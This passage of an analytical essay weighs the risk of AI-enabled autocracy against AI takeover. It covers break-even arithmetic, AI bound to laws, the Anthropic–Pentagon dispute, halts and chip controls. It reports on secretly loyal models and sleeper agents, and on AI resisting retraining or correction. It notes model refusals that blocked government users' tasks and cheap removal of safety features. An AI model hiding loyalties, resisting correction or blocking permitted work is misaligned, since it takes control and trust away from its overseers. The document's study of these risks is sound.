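The commenter evhub argued that Davidson is right if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. Alignment might be easy enough if training consisted mostly of predicting text, with a little human feedback at the end. But evhub expected developers to rely much more on *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things and receives rewards for good results, as OpenAI had done with its model o1. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment affected only the chance of a takeover or also how bad one would be. Evhub answered that it affected both,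 because it shapes the values of the AI that takes over as well as its readiness to do so. Davidson had a similar doubt about automated training, but evhub gave it enough weight to reverse the conclusion.

Another critic pointed to the many cases in which systems trained by reinforcement learning acquired goals their trainers never intended. One system meant to detect tumours had learned to detect rulers in the photographs instead. A third participant objected that this shows only that an AI may have a different goal from the one people asked for. Humans still understand what a ruler is, the participant argued, so the example is little evidence about alien values. The critic accepted the distinction but expected people to find the goals of more complex systems harder to recognise, and admitted having no strong evidence for this.

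People also disagreed about whether the niceness of current models means anything. A commenter compared Claude, Anthropic's model, to a covert narcissist that wants people to like it without caring about them. Someone else replied that Claude would then be expected to turn nasty if experimenters fooled it into thinking it had taken over the world, and asked for evidence that it would. The first commenter did not expect this of Claude at the time, but worried about much more powerful successors, whose behaviour nobody could predict from the character Claude then played.

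Experiments with simple games gave mixed results. According to the studies one participant collected, GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and human players in 37 percent. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to help one another, whereas groups of GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to. GPT-4 never cooperated again after another player's first betrayal. The participant noted that the models had nothing to win or lose, so generosity required no sacrifice. These models are also long out of date, and none of them had the option of seizing power.

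The objection most relevant to autocracy is about extinction. The critic argued that hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, while many of the goals an uncontrolled AI might have would lead to it. An opponent answered that nobody has yet held enough power to test this. Hitler, the opponent said, was sometimes decent to his inner circle because he needed its cooperation, but he might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with whatever he preferred. The critic replied that such a world could still change for the better, whereas extinction would end that chance forever.

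They then argued about whether a ruler would need other people at all. The critic thought that most human desires beyond physical comfort concern other human beings, even if the desire is to have them cower. The opponent thought that a dictator would find AI companions funnier, friendlier and more attractive than people, and might prefer them. A ruler who no longer needed anyone's labour might still want human company. That desire would be the last human check on the ruler, but it would give people far less power than being able to refuse an order.

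### A ruler with nothing to fear

In the 2026 debate *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, cousin_it argues that abuse grows with the difference in power between a ruler and his subjects. King Leopold II was good to Belgians while he was horrible to the Congolese, so his character cannot explain the difference. The early United States had no need of Native Americans' labour, and this did not protect them, so a ruler could still abuse his subjects even if superintelligent AI left him no use for forced labour. A well-meaning ruler could impose his religion or ideology on everyone. cousin_it expects rulers to choose AI that agrees with them over a wise AI that might advise against this, and predicts that flattery would gradually detach them from reality.

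Herd thinks secure power would generally make people better. In a longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), he blames most of the suffering under past dictatorships on greed, ignorance and incompetence. Every earlier ruler could lose power, and many risked torture or death if they did, so they acted out of fear. Their subordinates also lied to them. A Soviet regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled later production. A ruler with a loyal and honest superintelligence would have nobody to fear, could learn the truth by asking, and could make all his subjects rich at almost no cost to himself.

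From this, Herd estimates a 90 to 99 percent chance of good or very good results in the long run. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 percent for the people most likely to gain control of AGI, and says the 2028 American presidential election may matter a great deal. He says he is very uncertain and has found almost no other close analysis of the question. The historical support is thin, and everything he knows about late Russian serfdom, one of his main examples, comes from asking AI models.

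Other participants were not persuaded. One argued that comfort makes people complacent. A three-year-old whose every wish was granted by an AI would probably not grow into the best version of itself, they said, and an adult with unlimited power might not either. Another observed that many people who are completely safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might go on trying to control opinion. Herd agreed this was a concern but thought the easiest way to earn a good opinion would be to give people what they want. cousin_it argued that history puts an upper limit on how good people are by nature, and that the amount of easily preventable homelessness in rich countries suggests the limit is low.

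Herd also accepts that rulers have historically treated their subjects according to how much they needed their loyalty. He is betting that a ruler will stay kind after that need is gone. The bet requires an AI that obeys the ruler and is honest with him, so it doesn't support leaving AI uncontrolled. Neither debater wants anyone to make this bet. Both would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, or that it follow human morality instead of a particular person. Herd defends a single ruler only as less dangerous than giving everyone AI capable of taking over the world.

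### The break-even point

These disagreements determine whether the strategy meets the earlier condition, xD > yT + C. As before, x is the fall in the probability of autocracy, y the rise in that of takeover, and D and T are their harms. If the other costs, C, are zero, which favours the strategy, the condition becomes

T/D < x/y.

Suppose, for illustration, that the strategy lowers the probability of lasting autocracy by 5 percentage points and raises the probability of AI takeover by 2. It then helps only if a takeover would be less than 2.5 times as bad as the autocracy. If a takeover would be ten times as bad, the strategy would have to lower the risk of autocracy by more than 20 points to justify a 2-point rise in the risk of takeover.

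The 5-point drop in the risk of autocracy can include futures in which an AI takes power instead. Imagine 100 possible futures, 10 of which end in lasting autocracy if control research goes ahead. The strategy changes 5 of those 10. In 3 of them, the ruler is afraid to use hard-to-control AI and keeps his officers, as the strategy intends. In the other 2, he uses it anyway and loses power to it. All 5 count as autocracies prevented, even though an AI rules in 2 of them. Now suppose that poor control also leads to a takeover in one future that would otherwise have stayed democratic. Takeover risk then rises by 3 points, and the break-even ratio drops from 2.5 to about 1.7.

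All of these inputs are guesses. No study has measured x or y, and existing estimates conflict. Someone who shares MIRI's view that extinction is more than 90 percent likely must think lasting human autocracy is less than 10 percent likely, because a regime cannot outlast human extinction. The strategy could then reduce the risk of autocracy by less than 10 percentage points. If this person also thinks AI takeover is ten times as bad as autocracy, the strategy is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of takeover by less than one percentage point.

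Herd's figures lead to a similar result by lowering D. If his good outcomes are counted as harmless, all the damage comes from the horrible ones, which he gives a 1 to 10 percent chance. For the strategy to break even at 5 points against 2, a horrible outcome would then have to be between 4 and 40 times as bad as an AI takeover. Sauer, who fears endless torture far more than extinction, would accept that. But Herd made his estimate for the people most likely to control AGI. Anyone who expects worse of today's autocrats should use a higher probability, which makes the strategy look better.

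How long an autocracy would last matters as much as how cruel it would be. A regime with a 10 percent chance of ending in any given decade lasts a century on average, and one with a 1 percent chance lasts a thousand years. If harm grows in proportion to time, the harm from autocracy, D, is ten times larger in the second case. An AI takeover ten times as bad as the shorter regime would then be only as bad as the longer one. If the strategy lowered the chance of autocracy by 5 percentage points and raised the chance of takeover by 2, it would be clearly harmful if the autocracy it prevented were the shorter one, but worthwhile if it were the longer one.

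Human regimes have always ended, partly because rulers die. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* listed Stalin's advantages over a paperclip-making AI: he was mortal, needed sleep and love, and had a body that others could harm. Somebody replied that a ruler with obedient superhuman AI might become immortal and well protected against assassins. The same AI would replace the soldiers and officials whose defection has brought down earlier regimes, so such a regime would probably be harder to end than past ones. Extinction is the only outcome in the comparison that is certainly permanent. People who survived an AI takeover might in principle reverse it, but they would have to outwit something more capable than themselves and could not wait for a human ruler to die.

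The harm of an AI takeover also depends on what it replaces. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from humans losing democratic control of it. People who live under a dictator already have no say in government, so they might lose little more if the AI treated them no worse. But an AI able to overthrow a well-armed dictatorship probably wouldn't stop at that country's borders, and people in democracies, who took no part in the dictator's gamble, would have much more to lose.

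## The case for AI that answers to laws and institutions

A controllable AI need not do what its operator wants, though the debate about solving control first mostly assumes it will. Engineers might, for example, align a police AI with a statute instead of the minister. People who favour this approach want control research to continue, but with the aim of putting AI under rules and institutions that no single operator commands.

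### Why obedience is a lasting danger

An AI with goals that nobody intended is most dangerous while people are still learning to build such systems, and most of that danger passes if they learn to do it properly. An AI that does whatever its operator wants stays dangerous for as long as it exists, even if its first operator is decent, because operators die, retire, lose elections or change their minds, and somebody worse may follow. If there were, say, a 2 percent chance each year that whoever commanded the most capable AI would use it to seize permanent power, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent.

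Ordinary regulation may not be enough. A parliament could reserve the most powerful systems for elected leaders, list the permitted purposes and set a date for handing them over. But an AI loyal to the leader would not resist if he ignored those conditions. Other people would have to stop a leader whose power AI had multiplied. A country would face a similar problem if its army put the president's wishes above the constitution, however carefully the constitution regulated the army.

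Some supporters want engineers to learn how to align AI with democratically chosen values before anyone perfects intent alignment. Whoever first owned obedient AI would have a strong reason to block democratic alignment, because it would mean giving up power, and their advantage would probably grow in the meantime. If democratic alignment came first, AI that already served society as a whole could help prevent anyone from building the obedient kind. The usual assumption that obedience is a useful stepping stone would be true if everyone with access to obedient AI wanted the same thing.

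Engineers may be unable to follow this order. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung found that current techniques can align AI with very different targets, so a laboratory that could align AI with a constitution would know much of what it needed to align AI with a president. The right order also depends on which danger is greater. If AI takeover is the more likely disaster, rushing to build democratic AI before a rival builds an obedient one would be reckless, because haste is one of the main reasons developers might lose control of a system.

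### What the AI would answer to

A broad alignment target weakens the alignment dilemma because it leaves fewer people outside the group the AI serves. If the target is a law that protects freedom of assembly, for example, the AI also serves demonstrators.

A society's values are hard to write down, and people disagree about them. Law has a practical advantage because legislatures already make it and courts already settle disputes about its meaning. Supporters of democratic alignment would leave both jobs to people. The AI would learn the laws and rulings as they changed but would have no part in deciding them.

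Law has gaps, however. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a leading developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but management argues successfully that these would harm productivity. The AI will then carry out unethical but legal instructions, which could include planting a hidden loyalty in the next generation of models.

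The difference between static and dynamic alignment matters for laws as well as for rulers. An AI with static alignment to the law follows the statutes as they stood when its developers trained it. Neither a new dictator's decrees nor an elected parliament's legislation could change its conduct, and within a few years it would be enforcing repealed laws. An AI with dynamic alignment follows the law as it changes, so a ruler who controls parliament could ban assemblies and have the police AI enforce the ban the next day.

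Constitutions deal with this problem by making some rules harder to change than others. A police AI could likewise accept ordinary amendments at once but keep protecting assemblies until a court confirmed that a ban on them was valid. A ruler would then have to capture the court as well as parliament before the AI obeyed him, though the arrangement would offer no protection if he already controlled both.

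The most ambitious version would give AI no human master and enough independence to resist takeover by any individual. People would live alongside it as they do with a large public institution. Universities are one model, since academic freedom makes it harder for powerful people to bend research to their own ends. Electricity systems are another. They can work well under public or private ownership, and private companies could similarly run AI at a profit under heavy regulation. The closest political model is a constitutional court, since such an AI would strongly affect who could hold power.

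The drawback of this independence is that an AI would presumably need goals of its own to resist an autocratic takeover, and nobody can predict which other goals would develop along with them. Some, such as a preference for certain kinds of art, would do little harm, but others could lead to AI takeover.

### How the safeguards would fit together

Forethought proposes a more modest programme that keeps AI in human service but divides control over it. First, the *model spec*, the document in which a developer describes how a model should behave, would require AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. Developers would also write similar rules into their contracts with governments. The interior ministry's police AI would then be trained to refuse the minister's order, and the ministry's contract with the developer would forbid him to give it.

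Models do not always follow their specs, so several independent groups would try to make each model break its rules before anyone relied on it. For the police AI, a tester might describe the demonstrators as armed, split the operation into harmless-looking tasks, or claim that a judge had approved it.

A model could pass all these tests and still have a *secret loyalty*, meaning that it seems to put the law and the public first while covertly working for one person. This is Forethought's main worry here. A chief executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AI could order it to build a secretly loyal successor, which would build another, until such models controlled an army's robots. Researchers have already demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

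Auditors would check the training data, the training code and the finished model for secret loyalties, and AI that does research would have to refuse to insert them. Forethought admits that secret loyalties could still be very hard to detect, especially if the developer is technically far ahead of the auditors. It also wants security strong enough to keep all unauthorised people, including senior executives, from accessing versions of a model without guardrails.

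The other measures spread power more widely. Developers would tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and would give several independent groups access to their systems, so that no small group had sole access to the best advice. Legislatures would hire their own technical staff. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup.

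Whether buying military robots from several companies makes a coup harder depends on how much force the coup needs. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of an army's robots, and each company's robots have an independent 20 percent chance of obeying an unlawful order to seize the capital. A plotter who needs robots from at least three of the five companies succeeds about 6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if one company supplied the whole army. But if he needs only one company's robots because the rest would stand aside, his chance rises to 67 percent. The second case is realistic, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups. Using several suppliers therefore helps most if the other robots would defend the government, which requires more of an AI than refusing unlawful orders. It helps less if the companies train their models in similar ways, because the models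 are then likely to fail together.

### What a ruler could undo

A ruler could get around these safeguards by changing the law that the AI follows, by taking control of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and retraining it, or by buying a more compliant model. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. In one of its scenarios, a popular president wants AI throughout the executive branch to put his directives first, with only minimal checks that they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but he goes ahead, and the courts allow it.

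Forethought still expects the safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. No leader acting alone could remove government oversight, for example, or terms of service that developers enforce by technical means. Other safeguards would be harder to remove if they imposed little burden and people understood the reasons for them. Some leaders might never think of seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity. Forethought also argues that even powerful people have a good selfish reason to want everyone protected if they don't know who will end up in control.

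Retraining the AI may be the most serious threat, because a ruler could do it while leaving the law and the auditors formally in place. This still requires specialists, who can refuse or leak. Making AI answer to laws and institutions keeps a human check but moves much of it from officers on the street to engineers and auditors. There are far fewer engineers and auditors than officers, so a ruler would have fewer people to win over or replace.

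### Who may correct the AI

An AI that refuses its operator may also resist people who have good reasons to correct it. A police AI that refused to clear demonstrators from a square but let the ministry retrain it overnight might clear the square the next morning. An AI that blocked retraining would protect the demonstrators for longer, but it would also block an engineer trying to fix a fault that made it mistake funerals for riots. Correctability is valuable when the right people make the corrections, and the AI might have no reliable way to tell who they are.

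One solution would be to let the minister switch the AI off at any time but require him to get approval from a court and a parliamentary committee before changing its goals. He could then stop a faulty AI but could not turn it against the public on his own. If he switched it off, he would have to rely on human officers, who could still refuse his orders. This arrangement works only as long as the ministry still has such officers.

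The minister would have a serious objection, because he could not plan an operation around equipment that might refuse to work halfway through. An American appeals court accepted a version of this argument in September 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The case came out of a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It is a rare public test of whether a developer can keep its limits on the use of AI under government pressure.

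The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024 and received a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. By January 2026 the rules for military customers were looser than those for the public, and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The military rules had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Foreigners had no equivalent protection from surveillance, so even a fairly broad alignment target can protect only one country's people. The Pentagon did not then regard the two limits as a security risk. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 an agreement worth up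 to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for limits on fully autonomous weapons and on surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He added that without proper oversight nobody could rely on such weapons to show the critical judgement of professional troops, which is close to the argument for keeping humans as a check. On surveillance, he objected that the law lets American agencies buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a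 warrant, and that powerful AI could combine these into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic complicates the view that AI should simply follow the law. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, but Anthropic thought the law had not caught up with AI and insisted on limits that no legislature had passed. An AI that followed only American statutes would have had no reason to refuse legal surveillance. A company that forbids such surveillance may protect people better in this case, but it has no democratic mandate to set the limits.

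The government also had practical objections. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argued that the two categories left a considerable grey area. The official also said the military could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception.

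On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused two days later, saying the threats were contradictory because Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

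President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, and gave agencies that depended on it six months to comply. A little over an hour later, Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Several agencies blocked Claude the same day or within a week. A judge later found the measures unlawful, so human officials were not much of a check in this case. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

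The formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's declaration. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as applying only where customers used Claude as a direct part of military contracts. He also promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as it took to switch suppliers and the government permitted. Anthropic refused to change its terms but, unlike a mutinous army, did not withdraw its labour. Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language on the day the letter arrived and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

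### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, which challenged him in two courts. In late March, the court in San Francisco blocked the measures challenged there while the case continued. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other label.

In her full ruling in San Francisco on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot change a model, shut it down or see what users ask after delivering it to the military. The government then largely abandoned that argument and said it could no longer trust the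 company. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's continuing talks about using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work.

The ruling protected Anthropic but gave much less protection to its limits on military use. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude. If an official had used it for mass surveillance of Americans, the company might never have found out.

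The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important military operations to fail. The two judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), they also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once prevented it from doing tasks that government users wanted. In their view, balancing the risks was up to the president and the defence secretary.

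The two courts may have been describing different things when they seemed to disagree about whether the limits were technically enforced. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic worked with the government on a solution. The commercial version has a safeguard that can intervene when it detects harmful activity. The equivalent in Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Claude Gov might still refuse some requests because of its training, even if the contract permits them.

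Contractual limits depend on the customer's honesty, so Forethought wants developers to enforce their terms by technical means that no leader could remove alone. But if a model did stop when given a forbidden order, a government could exclude its developer for the same reason the appeals court accepted. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before they approve it. The customer could use such tests to learn in advance which orders a model would refuse, and choose a different model.

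### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

While the cases continued, the Pentagon changed suppliers. On 31 August, officials announced that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on the military's AI portal, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Michael said on 10 September that the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was about 90 percent complete. All the work on Maven, a platform that helps the military sort and analyse intelligence, had moved months earlier. The Pentagon then stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, which cites a BBC report of 5 October. This happened about two months later than planned because so many systems contained Claude, so being hard to remove gained Anthropic only a matter of months.

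Michael says that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, and that getting several is now the priority (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Forethought also recommends several suppliers, to protect against coups. But a government with several suppliers can more easily drop one that refuses. To prevent this, all the suppliers would have to keep the same limits, and competitors are unlikely to do so for long unless a law binds them all.

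On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably take the case. The court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory could free Anthropic from the label, but would not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude again or to accept the two limits.

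Anthropic kept its limits, and says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the limits no longer restrict the American military, which now uses other companies' models. This is a single case, and nobody in it asked Claude to help a president stay in office illegally. The government maintained throughout that it wanted only lawful uses. A developer that refused only plainly unlawful orders might meet less resistance, since its terms would fit what the Pentagon asked for. But its model would have to judge what was lawful, perhaps during a battle, and would sometimes be wrong, so the objection about unreliable equipment would remain.

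### Where the approach can work

AI that answers to laws and institutions has the best prospects in countries where someone can still make the government obey the law. Lin's court blocked a president's order against a company and kept it blocked for months while he was in office. A legislature could write limits into the government's rules for buying AI. Every supplier would then have to meet them, and no company would have to defend them alone. Forethought thinks such protections must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist with a coup. After that, a leader who already commanded loyal AI systems would have little reason to accept them.

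Countries sliding towards autocracy are harder to judge. A police AI trained under the old constitution might go on protecting demonstrators after the government had turned against them, which would give the courts and the opposition some time. The length of the delay would depend mainly on who held the model's weights. If the ministry had its own copy and a few willing engineers, the delay might be short. If an independent body held the weights, the ruler would first have to take over that body, which people would be more likely to notice.

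The approach offers very little in an established autocracy, where the ruler makes the law, appoints the judges and chooses the auditors. An AI that faithfully followed his statutes would break up a demonstration if they banned it. It might even strengthen him by holding his subordinates to rules he could change whenever he liked. Forethought analyses its remedies specifically for democracies, though it thinks many of the principles apply more widely.

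Democracies might try to extend the arrangement by offering their AI to other countries on condition that they respect civil rights. The offer could be attractive if AI produced very fast economic growth. But many autocracies would prefer to build their own AI rather than accept strict conditions, and under loose conditions the AI would do little to protect anyone's rights. A ruler who bought it would also have reason to fear what Michael's memo warned of, a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic could not control Claude once the military had it, but the ruler's suppliers really would have trained their AI to disobey him.

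## The case for slowing AI as a whole or keeping it from autocrats

A minister cannot use a police AI against demonstrators if he has no AI that can do the job. If AI were hard to control, he might be afraid to use it, and if it followed the law, it might refuse his orders, but in both cases he could look for a way around the problem. Two other policies would keep him from getting such a system at all. A *halt* would stop or greatly slow the development of more capable AI everywhere. *Denial* would let development continue in some countries but keep chips, model weights and AI services from autocracies.

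Under either policy, the minister needs his officers because he has no machine that can do their work. This is true even if he is reckless, whereas leaving AI hard to control protects the public only if he is too cautious to install it.

A halt also makes the earlier condition, xD > yT + C, easier to meet. It should lower the risks of both autocracy and takeover, because AI too weak to run a police force is also too weak to overthrow a government. If it lowered the risk of autocracy by 5 percentage points and the risk of takeover by 2, it would be worthwhile as long as the other losses it caused, C, were below 0.05D + 0.02T. Those losses could be large, since they include all the medicines and economic growth that better AI would have brought. But nobody would have to decide whether autocracy is worse than AI takeover, and control research could continue during the halt. Keeping AI from autocrats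 does less to reduce the risk of takeover, because the countries that go on building AI could still lose control of it.

### Why halt everything

MIRI wants governments to shut down work on superintelligence and expects human extinction if they don't. In *Alignment to Evil*, Tetraspace defends this position with an argument that even a dictator could accept: on the present path, superintelligence would kill the winner of the race to build it along with everyone else. A ruler who believes this has a selfish reason to stop, provided his rivals stop too. One company can do little by pausing alone. When Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model in November 2026, nothing obliged its competitors to follow.

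A halt may be justified even if MIRI is wrong about extinction. Suppose DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and it is perfectly aligned with the head of the programme, who decides to seize power. The AI could defeat the army if the president sent it to the data centres, and the programme head could ignore an order from Congress to hand over the system. Elections would continue only as long as he allowed them. The outcome would be much the same if the system belonged to a general in an autocracy, so which country gets there first matters less than people assume. Some supporters of a halt conclude that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if researchers had solved alignment.

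They see two possible ways out. One is AI that protects democracy by itself, though its makers could not then correct a mistake in how they had defined democracy. The other is to advance in small steps and give everyone each new model, so that no single step lets its owner overpower the rest. Let s be the leading developer's share of the world's computing power, and g the factor by which its new model outperforms the old one on the same computers. If strength simply adds up, everyone else can still win as long as

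g < (1 − s)/s.

A developer with 5 percent of the world's computing power would need a model 19 times as good as everyone else's to match the rest of the world combined. With 25 percent it would need one three times as good, and with half, any improvement would put it ahead. This assumes that the rest of the world acts together, which is optimistic. Keeping the best model's advantage small would also require an international agreement to monitor chips and shut down cheats, which is most of what a halt requires. The plan would also give everyone, including terrorists, access to capable AI. Supporters of a halt who discuss the plan regard it as a fallback.

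A halt would also give institutions time to prepare. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) argues that protections built into AI systems are too easy to remove. Evo 2, for example, was trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms, but its makers left out viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei). Nielsen thinks anyone could almost certainly undo this by training the model further on such viruses, since its makers released both the model and the training code. He would rather protect the world outside the AI, as societies do with fire. Societies rely less on safeguards built into matches than on measures such as fire-resistant materials and alarms, and the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014.

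Such defences depend on institutions, so building them takes much longer than the few months between one AI model and the next. Nielsen does not call for a halt in this essay and says that nobody has a convincing programme. But his argument suggests that a halt could provide time to build the equivalent of fireproofing against AI-enabled autocracy, which would be courts, armies and electoral systems that could withstand a ruler with capable AI.

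If AI development halted, rulers would keep the systems they already had, and engineers would go on finding uses for them. Existing models can sort informers' reports or censor messages, so a halt now would do more to preserve the check that soldiers place on rulers than the one that clerks and censors provide.

### Who would run the halt

Tetraspace worries about the terms on which a halt to AI research would end, if it ended at all. The governments that set up the halt would also decide how research resumed. If they used the time to found one careful project that could solve alignment, an authoritarian who understood what the project could do would have the army and police to take it over. He could then choose what the AI was for, and the halt would have prevented extinction but led to dystopia.

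Tetraspace's hope that authoritarians are too stupid to manage this is shaky. Stalin backed Lysenko and dismissed the geneticists, which hurt Soviet farming, but he also hired nuclear physicists and got his bomb. The people who care most about safety might even serve an authoritarian loyally and hand him a system that worked, for fear that he might otherwise hire somebody careless who would destroy the world. Engineers with that fear are a much weaker check than the officers in Dhaka, who could hold back because the worst likely result was the fall of a government.

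Tetraspace still supports going ahead with a halt, for three reasons. First, the Chinese Communist Party has to take part, both to stop research in China and to stay calm if somebody has to shut down a project in another country. A condition that excluded authoritarians would drive the Party away and doom everyone, whereas people can negotiate about authoritarianism separately once they have survived. As Tetraspace understands MIRI's public position, such a condition would shrink the coalition too early. Second, detailed plans for what follows a halt would make superintelligence look like a prize again and tempt somebody to leave early to grab it. Third, people who oppose authoritarians will keep doing so during the halt, and may have won by the time it ends.

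The last reason is the weakest. If each autocracy had a 10 percent chance of ending in any decade, about 27 percent of today's would end during a 30-year halt, and new ones would arise. But autocracies could still fall while the halt lasted, because rulers would still depend on soldiers who might stand aside, as Sheikh Hasina's did.

Tetraspace also considers withholding help with alignment, and with pausing AI, so that an authoritarian cannot benefit from it, which is close to the strategy of leaving AI hard to control. Tetraspace rejects this idea, partly because it amounts to deciding the fates of a great many people.

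Enforcing a halt could create a new source of unaccountable power even if no dictator took over the project that followed. Inspectors would have to know where the world's advanced chips were and roughly what they were being used for. Nielsen observes that surveillance has helped make fire, aviation and nuclear materials safer, but also gives the watchers power over the watched. He thinks relying on trusted authorities is a recipe for authoritarianism, and wants technical limits on what the watchers can learn. With homomorphic encryption, for example, a screener can check an order for synthetic DNA without being able to read it. Physicists have worked on ways for nuclear inspectors to confirm facts about a warhead without learning its design. An AI treaty would need something similar, such as a way for a data centre to prove, without revealing anything else about its work, that it had not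 trained a forbidden model. Nielsen says current understanding is not enough to build such surveillance in general.

### Chips, weights and services

Denial, the main remedy that Guest and colleagues recommend for the bad principal problem, does not need the consent of the countries it is aimed at. Governments could require licences to develop powerful AI and refuse them to anyone likely to misuse it. They could also restrict access to large computing clusters through domestic licences and export controls on chips.

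Guest and colleagues expect protecting finished models to be more important, because someone who has a model's weights can copy it and align the copy with himself. In 2023, it took only hundreds of dollars and consumer-grade computers to remove most of the safety features from a large language model. A ruler who stole the weights of a law-abiding police AI could soon have an obedient one without training a model from scratch. Developers would therefore need much stronger security around their weights, and publication of the most powerful models' weights might have to be limited. Such limits matter because the best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones.

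Developers can still let the public use a model without sharing its weights. In *structured access*, customers send requests to the developer's computers, for instance through a website, and receive only the answers. The developer can refuse a request or close an account. Anthropic lacked this power over the American military, which had its own copy of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off. Even with structured access, users can often trick a model into breaking its rules, and other developers can copy some of its abilities through *distillation*, which means training their own model on its answers.

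### American chip controls at the end of 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have repeatedly got round the restrictions. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the early controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that officials underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. The controls also relied too heavily on the speed at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or let buyers adjust after the sale. The controls were meant to hold Chinese manufacturers at 14 to 16 nanometres, but in September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a much more advanced 7-nanometre processor made in China.

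By 2026, the easiest way around the export controls was to rent chips in another country, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Many people doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to stop this. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department authority over remote access (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*).

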